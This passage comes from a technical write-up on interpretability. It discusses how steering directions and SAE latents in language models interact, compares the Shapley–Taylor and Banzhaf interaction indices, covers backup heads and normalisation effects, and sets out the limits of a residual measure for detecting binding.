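Steering gave a very different result. Ma and colleagues took 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B, each at a different layer, and tried 1,024 combinations. For each combination, they measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam.

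| Model of the combined effect | Residual | Rank fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.642 | 0.587 |
| Pairwise | 0.389 | 0.779 |

Adding up the effects of single directions is often a poor way to choose a combination. But the residual isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The directions are added at different layers, so the effect of an early one depends on those added later. Accuracy also jumps when one option overtakes another, so it would be non-additive even if the options' scores were additive.

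The benefit of pairs varied by subject. Rank fidelity rose from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry but fell from 0.506 to 0.416 in law, and fell slightly in three of the other twelve subjects. With 137 coefficients fitted to 512 responses, overfitting probably explains some of these losses.

*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that some single latents steered a model better than the whole selected set did, and attributes this to neglected interactions. The comparison alone doesn't establish that interactions are the cause, because simply adding the latents' effects would give the same result if some of the selected latents pushed in the wrong direction.

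### Scoring individual pairs

SAR combines all the interactions in a prompt. To score each pair separately, researchers borrow from game theory, with features as the players and the model's response as the payoff. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) introduced in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, works as follows for pairs:

1. Put the features in a random order.
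2. For features i and j, switch on only the features that come before both of them, and compute Δ for i and j.
3. Average over all orders.

A single feature's score is its effect when it is the only one on. All the scores add up to the difference between the response with every feature on and the response with none. For the product abc, Δ for a and b is 1 in the third of orders where c comes first and 0 in the rest, so each of the three pairs scores ⅓.

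Sixteen latents already have 65,536 subsets, so in practice researchers sample orders.

The pairwise model that Ma and colleagues fit uses a different average. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) show in *Faith-Shap* that a least-squares fit over uniformly random subsets gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which weights every on–off combination of the other features equally. For the product abc, each pair then scores ½.

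The Banzhaf and Shapley–Taylor indices can even have opposite signs for the same interaction. In an example from Tsai and colleagues, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and friction subtracts 0.1 for each pair. The Banzhaf index is about −0.11 per pair, close to the friction. The Shapley–Taylor index is +0.1 because nobody can achieve anything alone, so the index divides the whole final payoff among the pairs. Anyone who claims that two latents reinforce each other should state which index they used.

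Interactions also matter when these methods are applied to parts of the input instead of latents. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) masked words, sentences or image patches and fitted decision trees to the models' responses. Including interactions made the predictions about 15–25% more faithful than those from an additive fit.

*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring grammatical structure. In GPT-2, words that were closer in a sentence's grammatical tree interacted more than other words the same distance apart in the text. The paper calls the correlation between tree distance and interaction strong, but it was only −0.05 to −0.09. Interactions were clearly stronger within fixed phrases, especially idioms such as "kick the bucket". These phrases are conjunctions, like "Starbucks",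 and the interaction score has no sign or direction to show which word fills which role.

### Backups and normalisation

Some interactions arise because a model has backup components. In GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect object identification, several attention heads copy the right name to the output, and others take over when those heads fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing the three main heads reduced the margin for the right name by only 0.28. Removing all eleven main and backup heads reduced it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of their separate effects (0.67). For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were roughly additive, so strong interactions can be concentrated in a few components.

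*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) describes a similar case, in which GPT-2 small must complete a range of years with a later year. Removing one early MLP lowered performance by 0.374, removing another lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107. The finite difference is 0.374 + 0.517 − 1.107 = −0.216, which has the same sign as "a or b".

Backups are easy to confuse with conjunctions in such experiments. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports removing three features at a time from a model of cell biology. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects in 94.1% of cases and larger in only 0.14%. The paper concludes that the features are redundant and that the model has no gates that need several features at once. But removing all the inputs of a conjunction does no more damage than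 removing one, so a conjunction also makes the combined effect smaller than the sum. Backups make it larger than the sum, as the attention heads did.

Normalisation also causes interactions, because removing one latent's contribution rescales all the others. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites Rushing and Nanda, who attribute part of the recovery after a removal to normalisation.

SAR doesn't separate these causes because it squares every interaction, which removes the sign. Signed scores are more useful for telling them apart. In Llama-3.2-1B, *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that a feature for words starting with "J" reinforced a feature for given names (+0.156) but overlapped with one for "Jacob" (−0.375). Neither interaction binds a property to an entity.

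### How binding could escape the measure

SAR describes how later layers use a hidden state, not how the hidden state stores its contents. If a dictionary has a latent for red squares and the response depends only on whether a red square is present, removing that latent accounts for the whole response. The residual is then zero, even though the hidden state binds colour to shape. Conversely, the toy retrieval model's additive addresses can still produce interactions in the later softmax. Merged latents, such as the one for red squares, could also explain some of the SAE's advantage over rotated directions.

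A median over prompts can also obscure binding that matters on only a few of them. If 5% of prompts had a residual of 0.7 and the rest had 0.03, the median would still be 0.03 and the mean only 0.06. None of the six behaviours systematically varies which property belongs to which entity, so the small residuals are weak evidence about prompts where this does vary.

The edits are also limited to one token, so they can't measure how a model matches a name to a country at another token. Measuring this would require removing latents at the name and the country together, then repeating the experiment with the countries swapped. The crosscoder interaction metric covers several layers, but it also compares latents only within a single token's MLP.
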